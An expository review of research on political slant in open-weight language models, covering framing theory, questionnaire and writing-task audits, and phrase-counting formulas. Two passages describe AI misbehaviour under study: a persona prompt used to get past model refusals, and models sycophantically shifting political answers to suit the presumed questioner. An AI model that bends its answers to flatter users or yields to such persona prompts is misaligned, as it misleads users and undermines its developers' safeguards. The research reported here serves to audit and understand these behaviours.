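# Political slant in open-weight language models: word choice compared with stated positions

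## Word choice, emphasis and position: three places where slant can appear

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which word comes next. It can answer questions, summarise news and draft articles, and many people now use it for political subjects. Political slant means a consistent tilt towards one side across many outputs. It can appear in the position an answer takes, in the facts and arguments it puts forward, or in its vocabulary. Researchers measure these with quite different tools, and a model that looks balanced on one measure may look slanted on another. A single answer is rarely enough to judge whether a model is slanted. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that each slanted choice can be defensible on its own, with a pattern emerging only when many are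 taken together.

### Open-weight, base and instruction-tuned models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that anyone can download and run it. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. People often call such models "open-source", but the term is loose because many developers publish the parameters without the training data. OLMo is unusual because its developer publishes both.

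A developer first trains the network on web pages and other documents to produce a base model, which can only continue a text. Given a political question, it may produce another question or the rest of an imaginary forum thread. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) found that "yes" and "no" were usually missing from a base model's ten most likely next words, even where the question called for one or the other. Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes this training for OLMo 3. It begins with example dialogues and goes on to pairs of answers that teach the model which kind people prefer. Researchers often call the later stages alignment, and developers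 can use them to teach a model to keep out of party politics.

For an auditor, meaning someone who tests a model from outside the company that made it, public weights solve some dull but serious problems. A company can change a hosted chatbot overnight. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, who tested 43 models, describe their results as snapshots of particular versions for this reason. A downloaded file stays as it is. The auditor also controls how the model picks its words and can make it take the likeliest one every time, so that somebody else can repeat the run. (Repetition is rarely perfect. Aldahoul and colleagues warn that settings meant to remove randomness do not guarantee identical outputs.)

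Researchers can also inspect the internals of an open-weight model. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3, which share their pre-training data and differ only in later training. They then copied internal activations from one prompt into another to see how the model represented an ambiguous word. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. However, a downloaded model may differ from the finished chatbot that the public uses, because a company can add hidden instructions and filters to the chatbot.

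### One question, five answers

A text's position, or stance, is the side it takes on an issue, whether stated outright or plainly implied by its conclusion. A systematic lean in positions is substantive bias. Word choice is the vocabulary a text uses, such as "death tax" rather than "estate tax", and a systematic lean in vocabulary is lexical bias. Emphasis lies between the two and covers which facts and arguments a text includes, how early they come and how much space they get. Phan and colleagues illustrate emphasis with two sentences about a speech that use the same words but give different impressions. One reports that the speech was well received but included several controversial claims; the other puts the controversial claims first and the good reception last.

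A model can show political slant without believing anything. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as the pattern of positions it expresses, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from recorded votes rather than private beliefs.

Suppose someone asks whether the US Congress should give legal status to immigrants who lack it. The answers below are invented, and any slant in them favors the right.

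| | Answer | Words | Arguments | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amnesty for illegal aliens would raise tax receipts, but it could also draw in more illegal aliens. Reasonable people come down on both sides. | partisan | one each way | neutral |
| B | Legal status for immigrants who lack it would raise tax receipts, but it could also draw in more people without authorisation. The risk outweighs the gain, and Congress should vote no. | neutral | one each way | partisan |
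| C | Amnesty for illegal aliens would raise tax receipts, but it could also draw in more illegal aliens. The risk outweighs the gain, and Congress should vote no. | partisan | one each way | partisan |
| D | Legal status for immigrants who lack it would raise tax receipts, but it could also draw in more people without authorisation. Reasonable people come down on both sides. | neutral | one each way | neutral |
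| E | Legal status for immigrants who lack it could draw in more people without authorisation. It could add to housing shortages in some cities, and applicants who waited abroad would see others go ahead of them. Reasonable people come down on both sides. | neutral | three against, none for | neutral |

A program that counts partisan phrases, those that one party's politicians use much more than the other's, would flag A and C. A classifier that looks for the recommendation would flag B and C. Neither would flag E, although it gives three reasons to vote no and none to vote yes. To catch E, a researcher needs some idea of which arguments could have appeared, or a way to score the ones that did. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scores the arguments that appear, recording which one opens an answer and which ones the model raises only to dismiss.

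Real answers are harder to classify than these. "Amnesty" means a pardon for an offence, so the word itself implies part of the case against the policy. A classifier might well label A as opposition, and it might do the same with E. The boundaries between the levels are not sharp, and two studies may disagree partly because they drew them in different places. The table would work equally well with a yes vote and with "undocumented" and "path to citizenship" in place of the right-coded terms.

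### Where the distinction comes from

Scholars of news distinguished word choice, emphasis and position long before anyone audited chatbots. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to clarify a term that social scientists often used but rarely defined. He wrote that framing "essentially involves selection and salience". A writer selects some aspects of reality and makes them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. What the writer omits matters as much as what they include. Writers can make something more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

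Entman's best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% of subjects chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. When they described the options in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, now worded as 400 certain deaths.

Framing in this sense covers both emphasis and word choice, because Entman includes keywords and stock phrases among the things that carry a frame. In studies of language models, "framing" may therefore refer to either. Two of his warnings also apply to these studies. He objects to coders who count positive and negative terms equally, since a phrase in the headline matters more than one in the last paragraph. He also holds that journalists can follow every rule of objectivity and scatter some opposing facts through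 a story, yet leave its dominant frame unchanged. Many answers that mention both sides would have this problem, though Answer D would not.

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) examine slanted wording in more detail in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. They took 7,464 Wikipedia articles from disputes over neutrality and extracted the edits whose comments mentioned the encyclopedia's neutral-point-of-view policy. Each edit shows a sentence before and after an editor removed what they saw as bias. In a sample of 100 edits, 57 dealt with framing bias, which here means the use of subjective or one-sided words, a narrower sense than Entman's. Examples include "McMansions" for homes, "pro-life" for anti-abortion, and "liberated" where another editor prefers "captured".

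The other 43 edits dealt with epistemological bias, which is wording that implies a statement is more or less likely to be true. Writing that someone "claimed" something casts doubt on it, while "stated" does not, and "revealed" presupposes that it is true. A writer can use such words to cast doubt on an accepted fact or to make a contested claim sound certain. Most counts of partisan phrases miss this kind of slant because words like "claimed" aren't associated with any party.

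*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of the slant in American news lies in wording and how much in content, which neither of these works shows. Its dataset, BASIL, holds 300 articles in 100 sets of three, each set covering one event from between 2010 and 2019 as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators, who did not know which outlet an article came from, marked every passage likely to sway a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. They called a passage lexical bias if the slant lay in its wording, as in Fox's "barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions", and informational bias if it lay in the choice of a tangential, speculative or background fact. In an article about Democratic candidates demanding the release of the Mueller report, Fox added that several of them were also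 collecting supporters' email addresses, which is an example of informational bias.

Of the 1,727 marked passages, 1,249 (72.3%) were informational and 478 (27.7%) lexical. The lexical passages clustered near the top of articles, while the informational ones appeared throughout, nearly half of them inside quotations. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously try to avoid loaded language, and that slant enters through the facts they report instead.

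The exact split should be treated with caution. Before the two annotators of a set discussed their work, their markings overlapped poorly, scoring 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their own politics also affected what they marked: a liberal annotator might mark a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as a negative detail. BASIL also records slant towards people and groups, which is not the same as a side on a policy, and annotators can only mark what is on the page, so they could not mark the arguments missing from answer E. Still, a ratio of more than two to one suggests that vocabulary alone is a poor guide to a text's slant. Bang and colleagues applied a similar division to language models in 2024, separating the content of a model's output from its style.

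### Why the levels might agree, and why they might not

People who oppose the estate tax are more likely to call it a death tax. A model that learns to predict text will pick up this pairing, so its word choice and its stated positions could easily lean the same way. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it "said" or was it "claimed"?*, tested something close to this on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old models. They gave each model Wikipedia sentences from before and after a neutrality edit and had it continue the text. After the unedited sentences, GPT-2's continuations contained more positive words (5.0% of the text against 4.0%) and more negative ones (4.9% against 3.8%). The effect is modest and concerns tone rather than political side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which is closer to politics, finds that wording a question in terms associated with one political side moves a model's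 answer towards that side.

Ceron and colleagues found that every training corpus they sampled contained between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). They did not measure vocabulary, so a link between the training data and partisan wording remains an inference, though a natural one.

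Instruction tuning is the main reason to expect a model's word choice to slant differently from its stated positions. People who rate a model's answers will notice if it endorses a party, but they are much less likely to notice if it writes "undocumented" instead of "illegal". Training could therefore suppress stated opinions and leave the base model's vocabulary unchanged.

The clearest evidence that levels can differ in this way concerns race. Sun and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B whether it agreed with statements that linked Black people to guilt, weapons and other negative things, and separately had it match the words "black" and "white" with such items. Alignment cut the biased share of responses to the direct statements from 49.6% to 8.13%. On the matching task, where an unbiased model would score about 50%, the biased share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. They attribute this rise to the aligned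 model's tendency to read "black" and "white" as colours in the matching task, which meant that it did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racial bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also studied social stereotypes in Llama models. They found that alignment training sharply reduced the stereotypes a model would agree with but left its indirect associations roughly unchanged.

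This probably shouldn't be applied directly to politics, because matching words in a test differs from choosing them in an essay, and stereotypes about people are not policy views. The one comparison here that concerns politics is more mixed. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found stronger political stereotypes when the researchers drew them out indirectly, through variations in language, than when they asked a model to play a persona. Yet the direct and indirect results agreed in most of the models. Training may also affect word choice. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that nine models tended to drift to the centre when they labelled or summarised news. They suggest one possible reason is that safety training favours cautious, centrist language.

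### Neutral compared with what?

Every measure of slant is a distance from a reference point. On a political questionnaire, this is usually the midpoint of the scale, and in a comparison with opinion polls it is the public's answers. A phrase count may use equal resemblance to both parties. Recasens and colleagues used the judgement of Wikipedia's editors. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that studies using the first two reference points do not argue that the midpoint or the spread of public opinion is neutral.

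Stray and colleagues propose measuring an answer's neutrality by the approval it gets from each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂. They first exclude any answer that could be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. The most neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the exclusion, an answer that both sides disliked equally would qualify, because its gap would be zero. They tested this with 7,434 American participants and 20 contested issues. Answers with one short paragraph for each side came out best most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. By this measure, the default answers of Llama Maverick, the open-weight model among the five tested, leaned liberal.

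Approval does not show whether a claim is true, however, so Stray and colleagues kept to questions of value. For example, they would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing.

Phan and colleagues look for consistency rather than a midpoint. A model may take strong positions as long as it treats comparable subjects alike, just as someone who says "I hate cats" shows no particular bias against cats if they dislike all animals equally. But somebody still has to decide whether Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, are fair counterparts. A model that hedges everything would also look consistent, so the researchers score helpfulness separately.

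Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, doubt that any reference point is adequate. They argue that a moderate view is itself a political position and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees, and that developers can approximate it by refusing a question, sidestepping it or setting out the reasonable views. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, setting out all views can give a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. Other researchers avoid the word "bias". Aldahoul and colleagues think it means little without a defined neutral point, and Ceron and colleagues prefer "stance" because "bias" suggests something that needs correcting.

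They have a point, because a lean is not by itself an error. A model that correctly says the climate is changing will score closer to one American party than the other on many scales. The same applies to single words. Recasens and colleagues treat a verb that presents a statement as true as unbiased when reliable sources accept the statement, and as biased when only one side does. A model that wrote "scientists claim that the planet is warming" might score closer to the middle of a scale, but it would describe the evidence less accurately.

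## What models say they think: questionnaires and classified answers

Researchers work out a model's positions in three main ways. They give it a questionnaire, compare its answers with those of parties or politicians, or have it write letters and articles and then label each text's stance. Most find that instruction-tuned models lean left, at least on American and German politics. How far a model leans depends heavily on who asks, in what language and in what format.

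### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent picks one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models. All twelve tested a version of GPT-3.5, and only three tested an open model.

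The Political Compass Test is a weak instrument. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) objects that its makers have documented little about how they developed it, that some propositions are loaded, and that others, including one on astrology, are irrelevant. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts 36 propositions where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing one, so anyone who tends to agree with everything will score right of centre. Models still score left of centre, so this imbalance can't explain their lean.

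Faulborn and colleagues added political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, which gave them 89 statements in all. They put these to nine open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each statement came in its original form, in a reworded form and in a politically reversed form, and each form came with ten different lead-ins, making 30 prompts per statement. A classifier then labelled the answers. If A answers agree with the statements of one political side, D disagree and N are neutral, the model's bias towards that side is

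(A − D) / (A + D + N)

and its overall score is (right bias − left bias) / 2, which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Take a model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its left bias is 0.4, its right bias is −0.2 and its overall score is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score zero, which avoids the problem with the Political Compass Test.

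No model came out clearly on the right. In all three open-weight families, the instruction-tuned models scored to the left of their base models, though even the most slanted was only about halfway to the left end of the scale. Base models averaged close to zero, but their scores were unstable. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the lead-in said "give your opinion" and strongly right-wing when it said "please respond". The wording of the items mattered too. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but also that government should do more to make sure everyone is provided for.

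Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, used questions from American opinion surveys to test a much wider range of 43 models, 30 of which had public weights. Most leaned left or centre-left, and neither a model's size nor its openness strongly predicted its answers. To get past refusals, the researchers also used a prompt that told the model to play a character free of its usual rules, so an ordinary user may not see some of these answers.

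### Answers without a forced choice

A questionnaire works only if the model picks an option, and in early 2024 many models didn't unless ordered to. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test without ordering them to choose. Zephyr, a small open-weight model, gave no valid answers. The share of valid answers was 6.5% for Llama 2 7B, 45.2% for Llama 2 13B, and 75.8% for the most compliant version of Mistral 7B. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals.

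Most earlier researchers had told the model to choose an answer, and some said this brought out its real views. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side the model takes only when forced is poor evidence about the model. Small changes in wording also shifted the results. Mistral 7B's economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0 when they asked how it "perceives" each proposition instead of asking for its "perspective". Differences of this kind were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, so its direction was more stable than its distance from the centre.

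They also told Mistral to write opinion pieces and blog posts taking a clear stance on the same propositions. On 23 of the 62 propositions, Mistral mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in prose, and it never switched the other way. Of the switches that affected the economic score, 70% moved the model to the right, so Mistral looked less left-wing on economics in prose than on the questionnaire.

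These models date from 2023, and newer ones answer questionnaires more readily. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models for single-letter answers in April 2026 and had to discard fewer than 7% of the answers. The objection about forcing still applies, because a model that answers "B" may write something quite different in an essay. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It concedes that the fixed format misses much of what a model would write freely. This is a reasonable defence of using the test to rank models, but not of using it to predict how a model will draft a speech.

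### Comparison with parties and legislators

Researchers can avoid part of the argument over where a scale's midpoint lies by comparing models with real politicians. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties before major elections. They asked versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, all open-weight, to answer its 38 theses with "yes", "neutral" or "no". A model earned 1 point for matching a party's answer, half a point if only one of them was neutral, and nothing for the opposite answer. Its alignment with the party was its average score over all theses.

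Exler and colleagues scored each model by dividing the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties according to the model's relative alignment with each. They spaced the parties evenly in their seating order (Die Linke, SPD, Greens, CDU/CSU, AfD) on a scale from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, then averaged the positions of the seats. Every model scored below 0, which is left of centre. The average was −0.09 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, −0.14 for those with 32 billion, and −0.22 for larger ones.

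Those percentages look small partly because of the method. Any set of answers will agree with every party on some theses, so even a model that copied Die Linke's answers exactly would give seats to the AfD. The scale also puts the Greens in the exact centre because of where they sit in the chamber. On this scale, the parliament Germans actually elected was 37% to the right.

The finding about size is less well supported. It comes from a few models, and the largest were all versions of Llama. Faulborn and colleagues saw little difference between smaller and larger instruction-tuned models in the Llama and Falcon families, and Peng and colleagues found size a weak predictor across a much larger sample. The pattern may be real for these models on these German theses, but there is little reason to think it holds generally.

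Aldahoul and colleagues told each of their 43 models to vote as a member of the US House of Representatives on 1,221 measures that had come before Congress since 2007. They then placed the models among 1,327 legislators, using methods that put people who often vote alike close together. Most models looked moderate on a single left-right scale, but when the researchers added a second dimension for civil rights and social justice, the models were more liberal on it than most Democrats in Congress. Among ordinary voters in a national survey, the models were closest to strong Democrats.

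The models varied a good deal, with GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 among the most conservative-leaning and Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal. Llama's ranking deserves little weight, since it is a very small model and the only one whose answers changed much when the researchers reordered the options. A moderate average can hide strong positions that cancel out. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing.

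### Open-ended writing

*IssueBench* (2025) tests models with requests for help with writing, which people make much more often than they ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. It draws 3,916 templates from real conversations with language models and combines each with 212 political issues, phrased three ways, to make almost 2.5 million prompts.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted this method to compare American and Chinese models. They selected 60 issues from 13,374 news articles, 30 about the United States from Chinese media and 30 about China from American media. They combined each issue with 100 templates, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. Using three phrasings and two languages, they produced 36,000 prompts per model. They tested the open-weight models Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, along with the closed model GPT-4o-mini.

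Each response received one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. Human annotators labelled a sample of 500, with agreement of 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect. Lim and Röttger then tried six models as LLM judges (models that label other models' output) and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched the human labels best. The table below combines the "only" and "mostly" labels into "pro" and "con" and leaves out refusals, which never exceeded 5.3%.

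| Issues about | Model | English prompts: pro / neutral / con (%) | Chinese prompts: pro / neutral / con (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-4o-mini | 22.1 / 66.6 / 10.5 | 27.1 / 63.4 / 8.1 |
| United States | Llama-3.3 | 20.9 / 61.0 / 17.8 | 24.3 / 58.4 / 16.3 |
| United States | DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 / 66.9 / 19.2 | 16.6 / 52.7 / 30.2 |
| United States | Qwen-3 | 13.2 / 67.2 / 19.0 | 14.3 / 52.5 / 30.4 |
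| China | GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 / 54.0 / 33.4 | 31.3 / 49.9 / 17.9 |
| China | Llama-3.3 | 11.9 / 46.9 / 39.7 | 22.0 / 43.8 / 32.6 |
| China | DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 / 49.4 / 34.1 | 38.0 / 43.4 / 14.8 |
| China | Qwen-3 | 12.8 / 58.4 / 27.1 | 39.0 / 44.9 / 10.8 |

On issues about China, all four models wrote far more favourably in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek-V3's share of favourable answers more than doubled, and Llama-3.3's nearly doubled. Lim and Röttger conclude that models prompted in Chinese favour China and disfavour the United States, but their totals support the claim about the United States only for the Chinese models. Those models' share of unfavourable answers on American issues rose from about 19% in English to 30% in Chinese, while the two American models became slightly more positive.

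The labels also record a stance on an issue, which isn't always a stance on a country. One issue about the United States is "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", and an essay in favour of that isn't pro-American.

A model's origin mattered less in English than one might expect. DeepSeek-V3 was about as critical on Chinese issues as GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3.3 was the harshest of the four. To compare the effects of prompt language and country of origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Changing the prompt language produced an average divergence of 0.066 in the stance labels, and changing the model's country of origin produced 0.056. Language had its largest effects on issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and origin on issues such as American influence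 in Latin America. Lim and Röttger acknowledge that, with two models from each country, they can't separate origin from differences in training data.

DeepSeek looks much more partisan when asked for its position directly. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models directly about 24 mostly geopolitical issues. DeepSeek took China's side on all five questions about China, including those on Xinjiang and Tibet, while Llama 3 8B opposed China on all five. The two studies asked about different things and probably used different versions of DeepSeek, but the contrast suggests that a model can take a firm side when asked directly and still write mostly balanced reports on similar subjects. Alali and colleagues also found that changing the prompt's language shifted positions more than any other technique they tried,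 including giving the model arguments for the other side. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to back the side whose language the prompt used.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 16 languages, 14 topics and eleven models, including the open-weight Kimi K2 and Aya Expanse. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They converted the passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. A model's "neutral point" is where its neutral passages fall between its passages for and against the position. Comparing these points across languages shows whether the neutral point moves, but not whether it moves left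 or right.

The neutral point moved. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language shifted models in the same direction on every topic. The gap between the effects of language and model choice is much wider than Lim and Röttger found, perhaps because their issues involved conflicts of interest between the models' home countries, while these topics included public transport and renewable energy.

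Two things limit the result. All eleven models received the same translated phrases, so an awkward translation could have shifted them all together. Amayuelas and colleagues tested the effect of wording by swapping near-synonyms within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model, so translation could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. More importantly, systematic differences made up only 12% of the total variation. The rest came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model. The sensitivity to wording that Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 clearly persists.

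### Deference to the presumed questioner

A prompt in Chinese also gives the model a clue about who is asking. Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they adapt their answers to what the user seems to want. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this affects political audits. They asked six models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They also used the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew quiz, and all six models leaned left on all three tests.

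The researchers then took the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most and added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." This reduced the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats from 70–77% to 14–43%. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two models that moved most, and its Political Compass Test score rose from −1.26 to +0.73 on a scale from −2 to 2. Introducing the questioner as a progressive Democrat instead raised the share to 85–93%, a much smaller change.

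Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models already treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the questions, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. Adding a sentence introducing the questioner as an academic auditor hardly changed the models' own answers, as one would expect if they already treated the questioner as an academic.

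One objection is that a model may read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part, but point out that the models that started furthest left shifted the most toward the right. They take this as a sign of deference, because a model with firm views should resist. This inference is weak, because the models that started further left would also have moved further if every model had simply followed an instruction to sound conservative and ended up in roughly the same place.

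Törnberg and Schimmel's own check with other questioners also limits the claim. On the 30 most partisan questions, they introduced the questioner as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". The retiree and the ordinary American moved answers to the right by about 0.03 on their distance measure and the student by almost nothing, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the left lean came mainly from models adjusting their answers to suit academics, the retiree should have made more difference. Törnberg and Schimmel show that a score from one anonymous prompt is a bad guide to what a model will tell a user who has mentioned voting Republican, but they do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt, if such a prompt exists.

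### What a stance label leaves out

None of these scores measures which words a model tends to use. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher supplies all the political vocabulary and the model adds only a letter. An essay is in the model's own words, but the stance label doesn't record them, so answers as different in vocabulary as A and D in the earlier immigration example could both count as neutral. Lim and Röttger list as a limitation that their labels miss nuances of framing and rhetoric. The neutral point has a different problem. Embeddings can reflect vocabulary as well as argument, so a shift could come from either.

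## Counting partisan phrases in text

To measure slant in vocabulary, researchers need to know which words each side prefers. Most learn this from politicians, whose party is known and whose speeches are on record. The standard method comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which measured whether American newspapers wrote more like Republicans or like Democrats. Researchers have since applied versions of it to television, Reddit comments and the output of language models.

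### From speeches in Congress to a newspaper's score

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with the Congressional Record for 2005, which prints what members say on the floor. A program removed very common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "war on terror" and "war against terror" both became "war terror". It then counted every two-word phrase (bigram) and three-word phrase by speaker and party.

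Most of these phrases are useless for judging a newspaper. "Yield the remainder of my time" hardly ever appears in the news, while "third quarter" appears all the time and has nothing to do with party. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore kept only the two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005, and set a lower range for three-word phrases. They admit the cutoffs are arbitrary, though tighter ones did not change their results.

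The next step is to find the phrases that best separate the parties. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses won't do, because a phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat ever said would have an infinite ratio. They used Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if both parties used the phrase at the same rate. Suppose Republicans use a phrase r times and all other phrases R times, Democrats use it d times and all others D times, and N is the total of all four counts. Then

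χ² = N(rD − dR)² / [(r + d)(r + R)(d + D)(R + D)]

Suppose Republicans use a bigram 300 times and Democrats use it 100 times, and each party speaks a million bigrams in all. Then R is 999,700, D is 999,900 and N is 2,000,000. The difference rD − dR is 200 million, and the score is about 100. A bigram with 3 Republican uses and 1 Democratic use has the same three-to-one ratio but scores only 1, which chance could easily produce.

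Gentzkow and Shapiro print the formula without N, as does Rozado (2025) in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which adapts the method to language models. Without N, the score in the example is 0.00005 instead of 100. Leaving N out doesn't change the ranking of bigrams, because N is the same for all of them, but the score is no longer a chi-squared value and shouldn't be looked up in a chi-squared table.

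The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show which party uses a phrase more. A bigram with 100 Republican uses and 300 Democratic ones would score about 100 as well. Researchers have to get the direction from the raw frequencies, which here are 300 per million for Democrats and 100 per million for Republicans.

Gentzkow and Shapiro took the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length, 1,000 in all. For each phrase they fitted a straight line relating its share of a member's partisan phrases to George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that member's district or state. The line has an intercept a and a slope b. If f is the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

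Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

where the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. With one phrase this reduces to (f − a)/b. Suppose the phrase would have a share of 0.1% where nobody voted for Bush and 0.3% where everybody did. A newspaper with a share of 0.2% would then score 0.5, like a member from an evenly split district. With 1,000 phrases, those that change most with a district's politics count for most.

They scored 433 daily newspapers, which each used the phrases more than 13,000 times on average in 2005. The counts included quotations, which made up 10% of uses in an audit of seven phrases and 36% of the uses of "death tax". About half the articles containing "death tax" also appeared to be opinion pieces, which the search was supposed to exclude. Likewise, a language model that wrote "what opponents call the death tax" would be counted as using a Republican phrase, just like a model that used the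 term without attribution.

### Comparing whole distributions

Rozado built a newer list from congressional remarks made between 2010 and 2022, using only bigrams. To remove congressional jargon, he dropped any bigram that was not among the 200,000 most common in a sample of 5,000 New York Times articles per year. He also dropped the 100 most common, which included names such as "New York". He then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring bigrams for each party.

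Instead of fitting lines, Rozado compared the way a text spreads its uses over these 2,000 phrases with the way each party does. He measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Lim and Röttger used for stance labels. For two distributions with shares p and q, and with m as the average of p and q for each phrase,

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

In an example with only two phrases, the first accounts for 75% of the Democrats' uses, 25% of the Republicans' and 60% of a model's, and the second accounts for the rest. The average of the model's and the Democrats' shares is (0.675, 0.325). The model's shares diverge from this average by 0.018 and the Democrats' by 0.019. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model and the Democrats is the mean of these two values, about 0.019. For the Republicans, the average is (0.425, 0.575) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence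 is about 0.093.

Rozado subtracts the Republican divergence from the Democratic one. The model's score is 0.019 − 0.093, or about −0.074, and the negative sign means its vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'. A model that used both phrases equally would score zero.

This calculation uses only shares, so it ignores how often partisan phrases appear. A model that used ten of them in a million words, split six to four, would get the same −0.074 as one that used ten thousand in the same proportion, though most readers would call the second model's language much more partisan.

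### Weighted log-odds

The main alternative to chi-squared shows which party uses each phrase more and accounts for how certain that difference is. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed it in *Fightin' Words* by testing a series of methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000.

Simple methods of identifying partisan words gave silly lists. Subtracting one party's rate for each word from the other's made "to" the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican, because very common words have the largest random swings. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which makes sense, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. Deleting common words by hand is a poor solution, since it would remove "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion.

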